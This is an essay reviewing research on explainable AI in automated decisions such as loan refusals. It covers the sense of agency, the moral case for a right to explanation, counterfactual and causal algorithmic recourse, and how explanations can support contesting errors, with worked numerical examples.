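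Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, tested whether people could tell an AI system what to write by answering its questions instead of writing a prompt. Twelve people in Japan replied to formal emails using three methods, with six emails for each method. They wrote the reply themselves, wrote a prompt for GPT-4o, or answered multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had generated from the incoming email.

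Answering questions was the most efficient method and the least tiring. Participants were also more satisfied with it, and outside evaluators rated the resulting emails more highly than those written without AI. But participants felt less agency and less control than with either of the other methods. They ranked the three methods for agency almost identically (0.95, where 1 is complete agreement).

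The questions did not necessarily leave people with less actual agency. Miura and colleagues measured the sense of agency by asking participants whether they felt they had written the replies. Mostly they hadn't written them, so a low score was accurate. Someone who wants to deal with a tedious request and get on with other work may do that better with the questions, provided the reply expresses what they mean.

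A third system comes closer to offering explanations. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) presents a tool that shows its assumptions about a prompt, called beliefs, before it produces an image, story or video. If a user asks for a cat's party, the tool might assume the party is on a patio. A diagram puts solid borders around the things the user mentioned and dashed borders around the things the tool added. Users can edit the diagram and answer the tool's questions about details they left open.

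Eight people tried it for half an hour and rated its effect on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The averages were 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership of the work and 2.75 for authorship (willingness to claim public credit). All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. Four said the diagram, the part most like an explanation, gave them more agency, and two said it gave them less.

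One designer said that the questions had revealed "the things I didn't think through", which is what an explanation that informs forethought should do. But another participant, after choosing from the tool's options at every step, no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. A tool that offers choices can shape people's goals as well as help people reach them, and a rating of felt control may not show the difference.

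These ratings are weak evidence. The participants worked at the same institution as the researchers, there was no comparison group, and people compared the tool with others from memory. It is also unclear why questions raised the sense of agency here and lowered it in the email experiment. Perhaps people want a say in creative work that they don't want in routine correspondence, or perhaps the results differ because the researchers asked different things.

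Of these three studies, only Wang and Pushkarna's involves anything like an explanation, and it can't separate the effect of seeing the tool's assumptions from the effect of being able to change them. There is little direct evidence on whether explanations change people's sense of agency. A proper test would give loan officers the same scores and the same override button, show explanations to half of them, and measure both their sense of agency and what they achieved.

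A stronger sense of agency may not even be desirable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) warns of "customisation bias", in which people trust an AI system too much because they mistake its output for their own knowledge. An officer who has chosen which inputs a model uses might defend its scores for this reason. The survey adds that researchers haven't distinguished wanting a say in the analysis from wanting a say in the final decision. An officer could care a great deal about the decision and very little about the list of inputs. (Placebo controls raise a similar problem, because people can feel in charge of something they don't affect.)

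### The moral case for a right to explanation

Institutions may owe people the information that agency requires, whatever effect it has on their feelings. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues for such a right from five premises:

1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence an institution's rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected.
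2. A hierarchical institution that people can't realistically avoid is fair and legitimate only if they can advocate for themselves in this way.
3. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, whether software or officials make them.
4. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
5. The cost is low enough that nobody could reasonably reject the requirement.

Vredenburgh counts private institutions, such as banks, as unavoidable if they distribute goods that people can hardly do without. How detailed the explanation must be depends on the circumstances. If banks use many different scoring models, an applicant has less need for a personal explanation from any one bank, presumably because someone refused by one has a better chance at another.

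Vredenburgh defends the claim that explanations are better than other information with the case of a man with bipolar disorder whom several employers turned down for low-skilled jobs. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't realize from a bare fact, such as a "red" score, that anything was wrong. They need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant to the job so they can see whether the reason is bad.

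Planning requires different information, so Vredenburgh wants institutions to state their rules and explain what generally causes the outcomes they care about, such as loan repayment. A counterfactual explanation covers only the model's rule, so an applicant who follows one might turn down a better-paid job to stay longer in their current one, without becoming any better able to repay.

The premise about cost is the hardest to defend. A true account of a complex model may be too complicated for most people, and a simple one may leave out what matters. The bank could tailor an explanation to each applicant, but Vredenburgh accepts that this would be too expensive. She proposes instead that institutions describe their rules in general terms and that people have free experts who can apply the rules to their case. Caseworkers used to do this for welfare claimants in Indiana. After the state automated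 the process, claimants received "failure to cooperate" notices and had nobody to call to find out which paper or signature was missing.

Knowing a system's general rules can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used software that estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their yearly income evenly across the year, then demanded repayment of benefits from those who seemed to have earned too much. Many of them had seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that it was wrong about them without knowing the details of the calculation in their own case.

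### Planning a life over time

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) starts from the fact that people make long plans in which each step is a means to the next. Someone might take a course to get a certificate, use the certificate to get a second job, and save the wages for a holiday in Hawaii. Such a plan makes sense only if the world is regular enough to predict, understandable enough to plan around, and open to correction when something goes wrong. Algorithms and bureaucracies now decide many of the steps, so one refusal can upset everything that depended on it. If an applicant needs a loan to buy a car, the car to get a job, and the job to support a family, being refused the loan can also deprive them of the job and the means to support the family.

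Venkatasubramanian and Alfano conclude that people need recourse, a dependable way to get unfavourable decisions reversed, and need to know that they have it. Having recourse differs from getting one decision reversed, much as having a friend differs from receiving one favour. A friend would also have helped if things had gone differently, and people who know they have such help can plan without constant worry. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add a second argument for readers who care more about dignity than about consequences. On a common reading of Kant, human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, and recourse protects both.

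A calculation shows why recourse matters more to people with longer plans. Suppose that each step of a plan succeeds 90% of the time, and that recourse would rescue half of the failures. The chance of completing a plan with one step rises from 90% to 95%. For a plan with five steps, it rises from

0.9⁵ ≈ 59% to 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

The need is greatest among people with few resources. In a New Jersey study that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite, 42% of people whose driving licences were suspended lost their jobs, and 45% of those who lost a job couldn't find another.

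This is a strong argument for recourse, but it supports explanation only as a means to it. Applicants need to know what it would take to get a different result, and they could learn that from a published rule or a good adviser without an explanation of the earlier refusal. The information also has to stay true until they can use it, and it may not if the bank retrains its model.

### Objections to the right

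*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) questions whether ordinary people could use the explanations that current methods produce. It notes that some people struggle even with a bar chart, so an expert would have to translate, and people would then be trusting the expert instead of the explanation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report a similar argument, that interpreting explanations correctly takes knowledge of both statistics and the field.

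Counterfactuals partly answer this. Huang and Grote point out that children learn to reason counterfactually sometime between the ages of five and twelve, and most adults can understand that an extra €7,500 of income would have been enough. For anything more complicated, Vredenburgh proposes free experts. People would have to trust the expert, but they would still have agency, just as people who follow a lawyer's advice are still pursuing their own goals.

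In practice, a right does little for people who never use it. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) observes that very few people have used their existing right to request the data an organisation holds on them, and predicts that even fewer will ask for explanations. It adds that an explanation will often come too late to help the person who asked. An applicant who needed the car by Monday may have lost the job by the time the explanation arrives.

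Taylor argues that people want explanations partly to protect their autonomy, but that the explanations that would do so may be difficult or impossible to get from an opaque system, especially if people want to know its reasons. Taylor recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead. Vredenburgh's answer depends on what the system distributes. If it distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, institutions shouldn't use it unless people can find out how to comply with its rules. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, even if it is somewhat inaccurate. This conflicts with Vredenburgh's claim that false explanations are useless or harmful, because a simplified rule that is right about most applicants can still be wrong about someone who relies on it.

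Other critics think people have no general right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think such cases are too rare to support a right.

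Vredenburgh can reply that the argument was never only about software. It opens with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. If banks and welfare offices have often refused people without giving reasons, that may be a reason to criticize those institutions rather than a standard for new ones. Vredenburgh also cites existing duties as evidence that the burden is bearable, such as the American rule that lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit.

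Karlan and Kugelberg have a stronger argument about fairness, which auditors can check without explaining individual decisions. But audits don't tell refused applicants what to do next. The case for explanation is strongest for these applicants, and the bank is obliged to give them information they can use to plan. That information need not explain how the model works.

### Workers who pooled their pay records

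By pooling information, people can sometimes find out what none of them could alone. Adenuga and Dodge describe an example at Shipt, an American grocery delivery company that uses an algorithm to manage its workers. Shipt at first told workers how it calculated their pay, then switched to an opaque algorithm. Workers responded by anonymously submitting screenshots of their pay histories to the Shipt Calculator (Calacci and Pentland, 2022), which combined the records and showed workers how their pay had changed.

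Pooling helps because pay varies from one order to the next. Suppose that a new formula cuts average pay by $1 an order, while individual orders typically differ from the average by about $5. A worker who compares 25 orders from before the change with 25 from after it has a margin of error (one standard error) of

5 × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ $1.41,

which is larger than the cut. If 200 workers combine their records, the margin falls to about $0.10 and the cut is obvious. Pooled records can also show who lost and who gained, which matters if a formula moves money between workers without changing the average.

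The workers learned from the records what Shipt's algorithm did to their pay, without needing the company to explain it. They still didn't know how the algorithm worked or why Shipt had adopted it, and they had no control over it. But they could use what they had learned to decide whether to keep working for Shipt, or to put pressure on the company as a group. Adenuga and Dodge report that similar events at DoorDash, another delivery company, led to a new pay and tipping model and a class-action lawsuit.

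Refused loan applicants would find this harder, because they seldom know one another and may not want to share their finances. Somebody would have to collect their cases. Vredenburgh's free experts could do this, since an adviser who sees hundreds of refusals from the same bank can notice a pattern where each applicant would see only bad luck. *Enslaving the Algorithm* suggests that if many people used their individual rights to explanation at once, they might learn how a model works as a whole.

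## Using explanations to obtain a different decision next time

Refused loan applicants who can't pool their records may have only the bank's explanation, but they can still use it to plan another application. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision in future, and it takes the first decision as valid. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), someone seeking recourse accepts that they would not have repaid the loan and tries to change that, whereas someone contesting the refusal maintains that they would have repaid. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes cooperation, because the applicant has to believe that the bank's advice describes its model truthfully.

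Most research on recourse builds on counterfactual explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that these could help people without describing a model's internal logic. They proposed three aims for explanations: helping the people affected understand why the system reached a decision, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what they could change to get the result they want in future. One counterfactual may serve some of these aims and not others. "With a clean payment record, you would have got the loan" helps the applicant understand the refusal and contest it if the record is wrong, but it doesn't help an applicant whose record is accurate, because they can't change their past payments.

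### Finding the cheapest change that is enough

To find a counterfactual, the software of Wachter and colleagues searches for an altered version of the applicant, x′, that is as close as possible to the real one, x, and gets the desired score, y′. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the software raises λ until the score is close enough. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. A change of €5,000 therefore counts as small if incomes vary a lot. This measure also tends to leave most inputs alone, which keeps the explanation short.

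The formula allows impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, the network would have predicted an average grade if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. This is useful evidence of bias in the model, but the student can act only on the exam score.

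Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore limited the search to changes that the person can make. Their problem is to

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

Here, a is a list of changes to the person's inputs, +1 means approval, and A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. The software looks for the easiest change the person can make that raises the score to the threshold.

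For the refused applicant, who is 0.3 short, A(x) contains only changes to income and years in the job, because the missed payment is in the past. The condition becomes

0.04 × extra income in thousands of euros + 0.1 × extra years ≥ 0.3.

An extra €7,500 of income or three extra years in the job would just meet it.

Which change counts as smaller depends on how the software measures distance. Suppose that income typically varies by €10,000 and time in the job by two years. Under the measure that Wachter and colleagues suggest, the extra €7,500 of income is a distance of 7,500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.75 and the extra three years are a distance of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so the software recommends earning more. But a teacher on a fixed pay scale who has no plans to leave would find it much easier to stay three more years than to raise their income.

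For linear models, the search can also prove that no change would work. A retired applicant, for instance, may be unable to increase either their income or their years in the job, in which case the bank will keep refusing them for as long as it uses this model. Ustun and colleagues point out that most explanation methods can't establish this, because failing to find a change that works doesn't show that none exists.

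### Who has a route to approval

Developers can give people recourse or take it away without meaning to. Ustun and colleagues trained several credit models on data about 30,000 people, varying only how strongly the training discouraged the use of many inputs. This made little difference to accuracy. But some models left everyone with a route to approval, while others left some people with none. Among those who had a route, the median cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39 between the mildest and the strictest setting. (A cost of 0.20 means that a person has to move at least one input by 20 percentiles, for example from the middle of the population to the top 30%.)

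One obstacle was an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that people can regain recourse by waiting. If the bank likewise counted only payments missed in the past two years, the refused applicant's score would rise to at least 1.7 once the missed payment no longer counted, provided their income did not fall.

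In another experiment, Ustun and colleagues left people under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult then had to move some input by at least 66 percentiles to get approval, compared with 14 percentiles when the data covered all ages. A bank that checks only its model's accuracy could easily miss this.

### When one change causes another

Suppose the applicant follows the advice about income by moving to an employer that pays €42,500. Their years in the job fall from three to zero, so their new score is 1.7 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.2, the same as before. They would need €50,000 in the new job to reach the threshold. Side effects can also help. If the applicant stays in their current job and gets a raise of €1,000 a year, each year adds 0.14 to the score instead of 0.1, and they reach the threshold after a little over two years instead of three.

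Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, make this criticism of counterfactuals in general: they tell people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. In one of their examples, a bank approves applicants if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

Someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short, and a counterfactual might give them a target salary of $100,000. But if people in this position save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to their savings. Savings count five times as much as salary, so the raise is worth 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = $25,000 in total. A salary of $85,000 is therefore enough, which requires a raise of $10,000 instead of $25,000.

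Karimi and colleagues propose searching over actions the applicant could take, instead of over altered versions of the applicant. For each action, a causal model predicts all the person's inputs afterwards, including those that change as a side effect. Among the actions that lead to approval, the software picks the one that takes the least effort. They also prove that making exactly the changes in a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to lead to approval only if those changes don't affect any other input, which is true for few loan applicants.

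The method's weakness is that it depends on knowing what causes what. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (a 2022 overview) notes that a full causal model is often unavailable, and that nobody can guarantee recourse without one. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) works with less certainty. Using data on 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit, it simulates 100 possible results of an action for each person. A bank could use such simulations to tell an applicant how likely a plan was to work, but it couldn't promise success.

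Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They also wanted people to use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data, which doesn't require a causal model because a clerk's typing error in one box doesn't change the others. This is a reasonable defence of using counterfactuals to check a decision, but it doesn't make them good advice on how to get a different one.

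### A model that changes before the person reapplies

Ustun and colleagues define recourse relative to a fixed model, and Wachter and colleagues limit their third aim to the "current decision-making model". An applicant may need years to act on the advice, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. If the bank has raised the threshold to 1.6 by the time the applicant's income reaches €42,500, it will refuse them again even though they followed the advice.

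The bank could build in a margin by telling the applicant to aim for 1.6 from the start, which would take €45,000. But the applicant would then have to earn an extra €2,500 because the bank is unsure of its own plans. It seems fairer for the bank to honour its advice for a stated period, as a builder honours a quotation. That would cost the bank money if the old model turned out to be wrong.

Other applicants can also make the advice fail. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulated people who acted on recourse advice over time while competing with one another, and found the advice reliable only under very specific conditions. For example, if a bank has money for 100 loans and 150 people reach the old threshold, it has to turn away at least 50 of them. The simulation relied on simple assumptions about how people respond to advice, so it shows how recourse can fail but not how often.

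### A better score or a better borrower

A change that raises an applicant's score may not improve their chance of repaying the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues say that recourse should improve both, so that the bank approves the loan and the borrower repays it. An applicant who works overtime only for the few months that the bank examines may appear to earn €42,500 without becoming more likely to repay. If they get the loan and then default, they end up worse off than they were after the refusal.

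Some recommended changes would alter a model's output but don't look like improvements. Ustun and colleagues published lists of changes that would get applicants approved by models they had trained. One list for a 28-year-old included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. Lists from another dataset included getting a telephone. They suggest separating inputs that affect creditworthiness, such as income, from those that are easy to manipulate, such as a social media presence.

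The two problems are connected. Suppose that years in the job predict repayment mainly because steady people keep their jobs. Applicants who stay in a job just to get a loan don't become steadier, so the input becomes less predictive as more people follow the advice. The bank then has a reason to retrain its model, and if it does, the advice it gave to the most recent applicants stops working.

The bank also chooses which route to recommend. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh 2024) argues that recourse explanations have ethical downsides because they make such hacking possible. Huang and Grote describe it as picking, from the many counterfactuals true of a case, those that serve the institution's interests. For example, a bank could tell applicants to open a savings account with it when paying off a debt elsewhere would work just as well.

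Offering recourse may even harm some applicants. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) models a lender that can accept applicants, reject them, or ask them to improve first. The lender asks for improvement from a middle group, which includes people on both sides of the cutoff it would use without recourse. Those just below that cutoff gain a path to a loan, but those just above it, whom the lender would have accepted outright, now bear the burden of improving first. This is a theoretical result, and real lenders may behave differently.

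### Targets and instructions

Some applicants who are told to "earn €42,500" won't know how to reach that target, so a directive explanation adds an action they can take. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, distinguish specific directives, such as "pay off your car loan", from generic ones, such as "reduce your total debt", which leave the method to the applicant. They generate directives by treating recourse as a planning problem in which each action has a cost and some probability of working.

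Fifty-four people played a loan officer and ranked three explanations for each of 15 customers. Specific directives were the first choice in 49% of the 810 rankings, generic directives in 26% and plain counterfactuals in 25%, but preferences depended on the case. One customer, Evan, earned $30,000 and would have needed more than $42,000 to get the loan. Many participants found it condescending or impolite to suggest that he change jobs, take a second job or get a promotion, and one wrote that "telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done."

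The participants were choosing what to tell somebody else, so the study measures the preferences of imagined users, not decision subjects. In addition, the customer had got the loan in six of the 15 cases, so there was no decision to reverse. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) reports a less clear advantage for directives. Forty-two people rated explanations of credit decisions. Directives were better at making the steps clear, but counterfactuals did as well at helping people identify a feasible action. Perhaps people can work out for themselves that a higher income means working more hours or finding a new job, and need instructions only when the steps are less obvious.

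### Whether people prefer the smallest change

Designers of recourse software assume that people will accept and follow the plan with the smallest changes. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants entered their own details, received a refusal and rated five plans for getting approved. Whether they accepted a plan was unrelated to how far it was from their current situation. They were most willing to act on plans with the smallest changes, but their willingness was about the same for all larger changes.

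The study's design may account for part of this result. Everyone asked to borrow a third of their annual income, and a hidden rule ruled out any loan above a quarter of it. The plans came from the profiles of people who earned a third more, but the study left income out of the plans so that it wouldn't dominate the ratings. A participant might therefore learn that approval required a promotion, a better English test score and a LinkedIn account. People may have judged whether such a plan made sense as well as how much work it would take. They also rated what they would do about an imaginary loan, so they didn't have to act on their answers.

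Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima also ran a car-loan study with 534 people that looked at their first reaction to the refusal. Those who rejected the decision at first found the plans less reasonable and less feasible. Some changed their minds when a plan seemed to explain the bank's criteria or to be within their reach. So recourse often wrongly assumes that the person accepts the decision, and a plan may not address the objection of someone who thinks the bank has made a mistake.

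People may also disagree about which change is smallest. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), researchers estimated how much each participant minded changing each input, partly by offering choices such as raising an income from $5,000 to $5,500 or asking for a loan of $9,000 instead of $10,000. If someone chose the higher income, the interviewer raised the income target step by step and left the alternative unchanged. When 41 participants returned for a second session, most agreed with 40–60% of the recommendations that used the same weights for everyone, but with more than 80% of those that used their own weights. This is good evidence that people differ in which changes they mind most, at least in hypothetical choices. According to *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026), nobody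 had seriously benchmarked the standard measures of how hard a change is, either by computer or with people.

Another approach is to let people state their preferences. *GAM Coach* (2023) presents a tool in which users can do this, try different input values and ask for new plans. Participants pretended to be applicants who had been refused and continued until they found at least one plan they liked. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that these participants appreciated being able to ask what-if questions, but that counterintuitive plans sometimes confused them. Since participants stopped only when they were satisfied, their satisfaction is weak evidence of whether they would have carried out the plan.

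Researchers have begun to use AI models in place of participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) adapted the car-loan task to German credit data, with 200 plans for 39 refused applicants. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5 122B, rated willingness to follow each plan, and both gave higher ratings to plans with smaller changes (a rank correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The human participants' ratings had varied much less with the size of the change. Even an exact match with the human ratings would show only that the models can predict what people say about a plan, not whether people would follow it.

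### Following people until the next decision

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments that come closest to testing whether explanations help people obtain a different decision. Participants played career counsellors for students whom an algorithm had refused an internship. They read the refusal letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The algorithm had no information about when the college offered each course, much as a bank doesn't know that an applicant has children to look after and can't take on more shifts.

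In the main experiment, some letters contained a counterfactual and others contained reason codes, a list of the inputs that had most influenced the decision. Both led to about the same acceptance rate. But when the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, participants with counterfactuals got their students accepted later than those with reason codes. Most participants with counterfactuals focused on reapplying successfully, while those with reason codes more often considered speed as well. Showing two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate above that of reason codes, but students were still accepted later when the timetable was unfavourable. Adding the size of each input's influence to the reason codes did not significantly improve the results.

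Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments. This is a reason for caution about studies of preferences, including the one that favoured directives, because the explanation people prefer may not help them most. The result probably depends on how much relevant information the explainer lacks. A counterfactual leaves out little when the rule has three terms and the applicant's circumstances are simple. But an applicant who can't earn more may do better with a list of reasons, which lets them look for a route that the software didn't account for.

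However, the reapplications were simulated, and the participants were advising imaginary students. None of the studies described here followed people who had been refused until they faced a real later decision. Such a study is difficult partly because, as *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) explains, a realistic test needs people who feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in something that matters to their lives, and researchers can't easily create those conditions in a laboratory.

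In 2020, Apple launched Path to Apple Card for people whose credit card applications had been declined. Apple says that applicants may be invited to enrol if Goldman Sachs, the bank that assesses them, determines that they could qualify after completing a set of personal steps. Those who finish are invited to reapply. MacRumors' *Apple Launches 'Path to Apple Card' Program to Help Declined Applicants* (2020) reported that the programme could run for four months, with monthly progress updates and advice such as paying off overdue balances and reducing card debt. The programme therefore avoids some of the problems above, since the steps plausibly make someone a better borrower and four months leaves little time for the model to change.

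A high approval rate among those who finished wouldn't show that the advice had worked, because the bank picks people who are close to qualifying, and the most determined of them are the most likely to finish. A lender could test the advice by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive a counterfactual, a directive, a list of reasons or just the refusal. If 10% of people normally reapplied and succeeded, and better advice raised this to 12%, the lender would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to track approved applicants to see whether they repaid.

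## Using explanations to contest a decision

Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong and asking for it to be reversed. Huang and Grote think that contestation and recourse require different information. Applicants seeking recourse need to know what they can change, while those contesting a bank's refusal often need to know about things they can't change, such as their race, or about facts the bank got wrong. The bank also has less reason to help with contestation, since an applicant who finds its mistake may stop trusting it or sue.

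Suppose the refused applicant never missed a payment, and the bank took the record from the file of somebody with the same name. Without that record the score is 1.7, which is above the threshold, so the bank should approve the application.

A counterfactual explanation probably won't reveal the wrongly recorded missed payment. The bank can truthfully reply that an income of €42,500 would have been enough, and the applicant may spend two years trying to earn more for a loan they already qualify for. Software that looks for the smallest change tends to give this kind of answer. On the measure that Wachter and colleagues suggest, the extra income was a distance of 0.75. If the number of missed payments typically varies by 0.5 between people, removing one is a distance of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so the software suggests the higher income instead. Recourse software like that of Ustun and colleagues would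 never mention the payment, because it leaves out whatever a person can't change. That is sensible if the record is right, but here it hides the error the applicant needs to contest.

A list of feature attributions would do better, because it would show −0.5 for a missed payment that the applicant knows never happened. With three hundred inputs, though, a bank would probably list only the top few. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for the applicant. Their remedy, which needs no explanation method, is for the bank to show applicants the data it holds on them, ask whether the data are correct, and run the application again if they aren't.

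### Three senses of a correct decision

Anyone who calls a decision wrong needs some idea of what the right one would have been. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two standards of correctness and compare the actual decision with each. Suppose the bank wants to lend only to people with more than a 90% chance of repaying. Of all people with the applicant's true record, 95% repay, but the model estimates 85% because it was given the false record.

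| Decision | What it depends on | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether this applicant would in fact repay | Approve, if the applicant is one of the 95% |
| Epistemically correct | The true chance of repayment, given the applicant's true features | Approve, since 95% is above 90% |
| Actual | The model's estimate, given the recorded features | Refuse, since 85% is below 90% |

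The bank should approve if p(x) > τ, where τ is its threshold, but it actually approves if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability and x̃ is the recorded data, and either can be wrong.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. A decision can be contestable in only one of these ways. Five in a hundred people with the applicant's true record will default, and refusing one of those five is epistemically wrong but normatively right. Since nobody can identify those five in advance, applicants can usually hope to show only that the refusal was epistemically wrong.

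Both standards are the bank's own. Freiesleben and colleagues chose them because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank committed to its principles can't easily dismiss an argument based on them. But the framework does little for an applicant who objects to the principles themselves, for example because the threshold is too strict or the data reflect past discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that these are good reasons to contest a decision, but leave them to research on fairness.

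They also define two weaker conditions. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model would decide some similar case wrongly. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate is wrong for some similar case, even if every decision is correct. Most models make errors somewhere, so neither condition gives much reason to reverse a particular refusal.

### What an odd explanation proves

Legal scholars have suggested that people can contest decisions by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. Their model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. In the LIME explanation, asking for more money also raised this applicant's score. Most people expect that similar applicants will get the same answer and that a bigger loan will be harder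 to get, and this model violates both expectations.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even so, the applicant has shown only that there is an error somewhere nearby. They prove it with an invented model. Each applicant has a single feature, x, which equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank should approve everyone above 0.5. The faulty model estimates the chance as 2x if x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. Here are four applicants:

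| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 could learn from a counterfactual that the model would have approved them at 0.26. People this similar should get the same decision, so one of the two decisions is wrong. The approval at 0.26 is the mistake, and the refusal at 0.20 should stand. Around 0.60, LIME would report that a higher x lowers the estimate, which is the reverse of the truth, yet the model rightly approves everyone in that area.

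The same thing happens with Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model almost always gives the same output. For someone at 0.55, it could report that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. That would expose wrong approvals just below 0.5, but the approval at 0.55 is correct.

The proof shows that an odd explanation doesn't guarantee that the decision was wrong. It doesn't show how often odd explanations accompany wrong decisions, which a bank would want to know before deciding whether to take such complaints seriously. The bank could find out by checking whether it had misjudged past applicants more often when the explanations for its decisions were odd.

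In the German example, the model's poor accuracy gives the applicant a better argument than the odd explanation does. Freiesleben and colleagues let this model overfit, and it classified about 68% of the 200 test borrowers correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. Their reported error rates imply that the model refused about 70 of the 200, about 37 of whom were good borrowers. So a refused applicant who knew only that this model had decided their case could say that the refusal was more likely wrong than right.

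The ordering of the levels also has a gap. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an epistemically wrong decision implies that the model makes an error nearby, but the proof assumes that the recorded data are correct, which they aren't in the loan case. The bank's model may be right about everyone who really has missed a payment, in which case no explanation of it will look odd, however carefully the applicant reads it.

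### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger kinds of evidence. The most straightforward is incorrect data. If the applicant can prove that a recorded value is false, and the model would have approved them with the true value, then the refusal was wrong by the bank's own standards. This argument assumes that the model decides correctly when given correct data, but a bank could deny this only by casting doubt on its own model.

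The applicant has to see the recorded data and find out what the model would decide with the corrected data, because many errors don't affect the decision. If the bank had recorded three years in the job instead of four, correcting the error would raise the score from 1.2 to 1.3 and the bank would still refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, which lets them enter a limited number of alternative values and see the result.

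Another kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set its starting point. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. If approval is correct, 60 of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. Either way, a model picked at random had at least a 40% chance of getting this applicant wrong:

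chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

This is a good reason to tell applicants about the disagreement, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal. The 40% describes the bank's procedure for choosing a model, so we can't tell from it whether this refusal was one of the errors. Most of the models would also refuse this applicant. An applicant whom 60 of the models would approve has a much stronger case, although the formula gives 40% for both. Even if all 100 models agreed, they might all be wrong about self-employed people because they learned from the same misleading data, and the formula would still put the minimum chance of error at zero. I expect most banks would treat a split like this as a reason to have a person look at the file.

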